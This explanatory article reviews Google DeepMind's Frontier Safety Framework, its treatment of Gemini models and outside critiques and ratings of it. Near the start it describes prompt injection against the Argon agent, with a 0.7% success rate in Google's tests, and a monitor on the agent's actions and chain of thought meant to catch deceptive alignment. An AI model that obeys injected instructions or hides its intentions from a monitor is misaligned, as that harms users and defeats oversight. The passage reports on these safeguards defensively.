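When Argon works as an agent, one danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a piece of code that the agent reads. Punto Informatico reports that Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests. At that rate, an attacker who planted the same instructions in a thousand places would succeed about seven times.

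Google also trained Argon to stay within the limits of the system it works in, to report bad results honestly and to stop and ask a human for confirmation. A monitor reads the agent's actions and chain of thought in real time so it can block violations before they happen. Version 2.0 of the framework had proposed monitoring a model's reasoning to counter deceptive alignment. Reading the actions as well is useful because a model's written reasoning may leave out what it intends to do.

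Google did not give cyber defenders early access to every model in the family. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model on 18 November. *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, notes that Neon went straight to paying customers, whereas Argon and another model, Carbon, had gone to cyber defenders first. With security filters off, Neon scored 48.3% on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, against 54.8% for Carbon, although Neon's best score on a general index of ability was slightly higher. Neon's lower hacking score is one possible reason for the simpler release. Another is that the earlier releases had already given defenders access to a model that was better at hacking.

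### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasters' earlier date, 2025, was too soon for at least some abilities, but their later date, 2027, could still be right. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the first CCL for autonomy or cyber uplift in 2025, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the cyber CCL in February 2026. According to Google's findings, AI could not yet fully automate AI research in October 2026 either.

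Phuong did not say which levels the forecasters expected in which year, so her talk isn't enough to score their forecasts exactly. They also answered before Google published any CCLs, several of which it has since rewritten. But they were right to expect a short wait. About two years after they answered, Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber, and less than a year after that, Google was giving defenders a head start with its next major model.

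## How have outside observers judged the framework and Google's use of it?

Outsiders cannot repeat most of Google's tests, so they judge the framework's text and Google's public conduct. Reviewers of the text usually complain that it gives Google too much discretion. Others have looked mainly at whether Google publishes safety results when it said it would.

### The first reviews and the team's reply

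Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, reviewed version 1.0 within days of its launch in May 2024 and called it "weak and unambitious". He mainly objected that it contained aims but no commitments. Google wrote that it aimed to test its models at set intervals, and never used the word "commit". The framework did not link safeguards to test results, so readers could not tell what Google would have to do when a model reached a threshold. Google also did not promise to publish its results. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether "deployment" included use inside the company, which matters because a developer might run serious risks by using its own models to build better ones.

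He did find the plans for testing reasonable. He had heard that the safety team had better and more detailed plans than the document showed, and he wondered whether Google had rushed to publish it before the Seoul summit.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), the blogger "thezvi" who later reviewed Gemini 3, agreed in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework was weak. But he thought any framework was far better than none, because people can only criticise a plan they can see. He also gave Google credit for binding the whole company, whereas OpenAI's framework did not cover Microsoft, with which OpenAI shared its models.

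Mowshowitz thought most of the thresholds were far too high. He called the autonomy CCL "a five alarm fire", dangerous enough that OpenAI would have to halt training under its own rules. He also thought the gaps between tests were too long. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold and OpenAI at every doubling. The wider the gap, the more a developer relies on abilities growing smoothly with compute. Mowshowitz also noticed that the framework left out persuasion, although DeepMind's own tests covered it, and he expected Google to fix this. Google added harmful manipulation 16 months later.

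The team replied in August 2024. It conceded that the framework contained no commitments, explaining that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to change. It argued that what mattered was whether the work got done, and pointed to the tests it had run and reported for Gemini 1.5, which it thought sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. It also said that matching safeguards to CCLs was a high priority, and version 2.0 later recommended a security level for each CCL.

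The reply is partly convincing, since the tests of 2024 were too rough to support a binding rule. But it relies on outsiders judging Google by what it does, which they can do only if Google publishes its results promptly. Seven months later, Google did not promptly publish its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

TIME reported most of the sequence of events in 2025:

- On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. Within days it gave access to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
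- On 2 April, a spokesperson said that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card with only a brief section on safety tests.
- On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. These showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.
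- In late June, Google appeared to publish a longer report, as Nolan (2025) wrote in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories. They objected that Google had released the model without a safety evaluation report, that the later model card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part.

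The signatories asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model along with the dates of their work.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute and other outside testers such as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

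Google had defended the report's absence in April. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental, that the company had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But by then the model was open to every free user, which made this defence less reasonable than it would have been for a small trial.

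The case that Google broke the Seoul commitments is stronger on disclosing outside involvement than on publication timing or independent testing. The passages quoted in the letter set no deadline for publication and call for independent evaluators only "as appropriate", so Google can argue that it tested the model in time and only published late. But the companies had also promised to explain how outside bodies, including governments, take part in their risk assessments. Nolan and Kahn had asked about the British institute by early April, and Google did not give a clear answer until late August.

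They also cite Google's earlier promise, made at the White House in July 2023, to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google itself advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals.

For 34 days, the public had no detailed results to check, though none of this shows that Google skipped its tests or that the model was dangerous. Other companies behaved similarly or worse. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the launch, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. By November 2025, Google was publishing a framework report with its main new model, though it is unclear whether the letter contributed to this.

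### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade AI companies twice a year for its *AI Safety Index*. Google received a C− in the summer 2025 edition, which the institute announced under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google's grade rose to a C in the winter 2025 edition and stayed there in the latest edition, published in July 2026.

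| Google's grades | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (score) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C− | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D− | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | C− | C− |
| Information sharing | B | C | B− |

In July 2026 Google ranked third of nine companies, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28), on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. No company scored above a C+.

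For that edition, seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six domains. They had public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the answers to a survey, which Google completed. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

In the document itself, the reviewers liked how Google had matched its thresholds to RAND's security levels. They disliked the lack of measurable thresholds and could not tell which body inside Google could stop a deployment independently of its executives. They also judged that Google had "effectively voided" the pause commitments of earlier versions. Their recommendations included an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

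The reviewers wanted more detail in Google's model cards and noted that Google had no formal audit of its safety evaluations. They discounted some of its external testing because Google offers to pay the testers. No company in the index had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, so it comes closer to measuring what the CBRN and cyber CCLs describe than a question-and-answer test does.

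Changes in the text do not easily explain Google's fall from C+ to C for safety frameworks. Google had already dropped the hold on development in version 3.0, before it received a C+ in the December edition, and version 3.1 then raised the recommended security. But between the two grades, the panel gained a member and Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause, which one reviewer thought had undermined every company's framework. With so few graders and no fixed weights, a one-step drop is weak evidence that the framework got worse.

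Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). He said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Google's written rules bar such a release. But the rules also make an allowance for rivals' models, which is closer to the panel's complaint that companies excuse themselves from strict rules when their competitors have none.

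The panel's views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute acknowledges that it cannot check what companies report about themselves.

### Scoring the documents alone

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, looks only at what companies have written down. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas.

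SaferAI assessed version 3.0 of Google's framework and gave it 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 27% for treating them and 11% for governance. Its average of 20% placed Google fifth of twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Google came second to OpenAI on covering known risks, although Google was the only company to address all four areas SaferAI looked for: CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and machine learning research. Google's governance score was the third lowest.

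SaferAI's score of 20% is not necessarily a harsher judgment than the C, because the two scales have little in common. SaferAI measures frameworks against industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would still score only 51%. It would score 75% on governance, Google's weakest area, so Google could improve a great deal there by adopting rules that other companies have already written.

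Stelling and colleagues say that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, and that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that scored 24% and ranked two places above Google.

The wording of a framework now matters legally, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law may also give companies a reason to keep their rules vague, since vague rules are harder to violate.

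METR, the non-profit that advised Google on the first two versions, compares the same twelve companies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and a procedure for updates. Google's policy has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The comparison shows what a policy covers, but not how strong its provisions are.

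### Where the ratings disagree

Observers disagree most clearly about pausing development. METR counts version 3.0 among the policies with conditions for halting development, while the index's reviewers consider Google's pause commitments void. Both readings have some basis in the text, which still sets conditions for continuing development but no longer mentions putting it on hold.

Raters also disagree on whether Google or Meta ranks higher. SaferAI scored Meta at 21%, one point above Google, because Meta describes its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google relies more on phrases that leave it discretion. The Future of Life Institute's panel gives Google 2.01 overall and Meta 1.32, and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gives Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the last two ratings also count research,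 model cards and other practices.

Scope cannot fully explain the difference, though. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did the grading and still put Google (C) slightly above Meta (C−). Part of the difference must come from the judges or from changes to the documents between the two assessments. Both margins are small, and neither is good evidence that one company's framework is better than the other's.

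The critics agree that governance is a weakness. SaferAI scored Google lower on governance than on any other area, and the index's panel could not find out who has the power to stop a launch.

### Version 3.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a more favourable review by a member of GovAI writing in a personal capacity, called the April 2026 update "a meaningful improvement". The reviewer considered the TCLs good practice because they require action before a risk becomes severe, and thought other companies should consider something similar. The reviewer also welcomed security level 2+, since companies increasingly recognise their own insiders as a serious threat, and noted that Google had kept its rules in one document, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate frameworks to comply with the law.

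The reviewer's criticisms were mostly about who checks Google's judgement. Google may consult outsiders "as needed", but it does not specify when, what role they will have or what information they will receive. The governance section leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to publishing reports on the overall risk of its models and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. The reviewer also thought the stealth TCL was perhaps the most important to get right, but found its definition vague and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

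This review's praise for the update is compatible with the lower grade in the July index. The GovAI reviewer mainly compared version 3.1 with the previous version, while the panel graded Google against an absolute standard. Both found the same weakness in governance.

The index's evidence ends almost four months before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, and the SaferAI and METR comparisons are older still, so none of these ratings covers the Argon report. Google acted differently at this launch than it had in 2025. It kept the model from the public at first, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. When it opened Argon to everyone, Dragan and Popa published their account of its safety the same day, and Google's full report is dated the same month.

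That report includes outside testing, so Google is already doing some of what the GovAI reviewer wanted the rules to require. But readers see the testers' work through Google's own report, and version 3.1 does not require Google to use outside testers for its next model.
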